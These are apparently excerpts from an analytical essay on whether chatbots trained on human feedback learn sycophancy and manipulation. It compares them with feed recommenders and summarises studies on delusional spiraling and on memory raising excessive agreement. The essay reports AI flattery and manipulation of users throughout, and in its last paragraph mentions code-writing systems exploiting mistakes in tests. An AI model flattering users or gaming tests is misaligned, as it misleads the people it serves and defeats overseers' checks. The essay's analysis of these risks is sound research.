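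*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates her beliefs rationally while talking to a chatbot that chooses some of its replies to validate her. In one version, she knows the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. On average she learns roughly how sycophantic it is, yet she can still become confident in something false. If the chatbot flatters her too much, she quickly notices and grows sceptical. Warnings about sycophancy may therefore protect users less against a moderately sycophantic chatbot than against a blatant one, though a model of ideal reasoners can't show how often real people are misled.

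Premise 4 depends largely on how well a system can model people. A recommender trained from scratch on clicks has to learn which items provoke a response, but a language model has already learned from human writing what flattery, reassurance and persuasion look like, so training may only need to make them more frequent. That could explain why harmful behaviour appeared so quickly in the simulated conversations. Results were similar across models of different sizes, which shows that the problem wasn't limited to one model but doesn't show that it grows with capability. The two kinds of system are also converging, since YouTube has adapted a pre-trained language model to recommend videos.

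The feed recommender RLUR learned from weeks of visits, whereas the published chatbot experiments mostly rewarded single replies. Memory features are giving chatbots a longer record of each user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real context from 38 users. Profiles stored in memory were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models echoed a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately from the context. Some also became more agreeable with synthetic context that came from no user, so knowledge of the person doesn't fully explain the effect. But a chatbot can remember a user without being rewarded for her behaviour the following month.

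The two also differ in who supplies the reward. A feed gets some signal from almost everyone, including people who scroll past, while chatbot ratings come from the few who press a button, so training may give those people's tastes too much weight. Many chatbots instead learn mainly from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to target individuals, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge a reply and can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. This protection is weaker if annotators chat with the model, as some of Meta's do, because they may reveal something about themselves.

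Some AI systems earn most of their reward without human reactions. A system that writes code, for example, may be rewarded when the code passes automated tests. It could still exploit mistakes in the tests, but it could not earn more of that reward by changing anyone's preferences.
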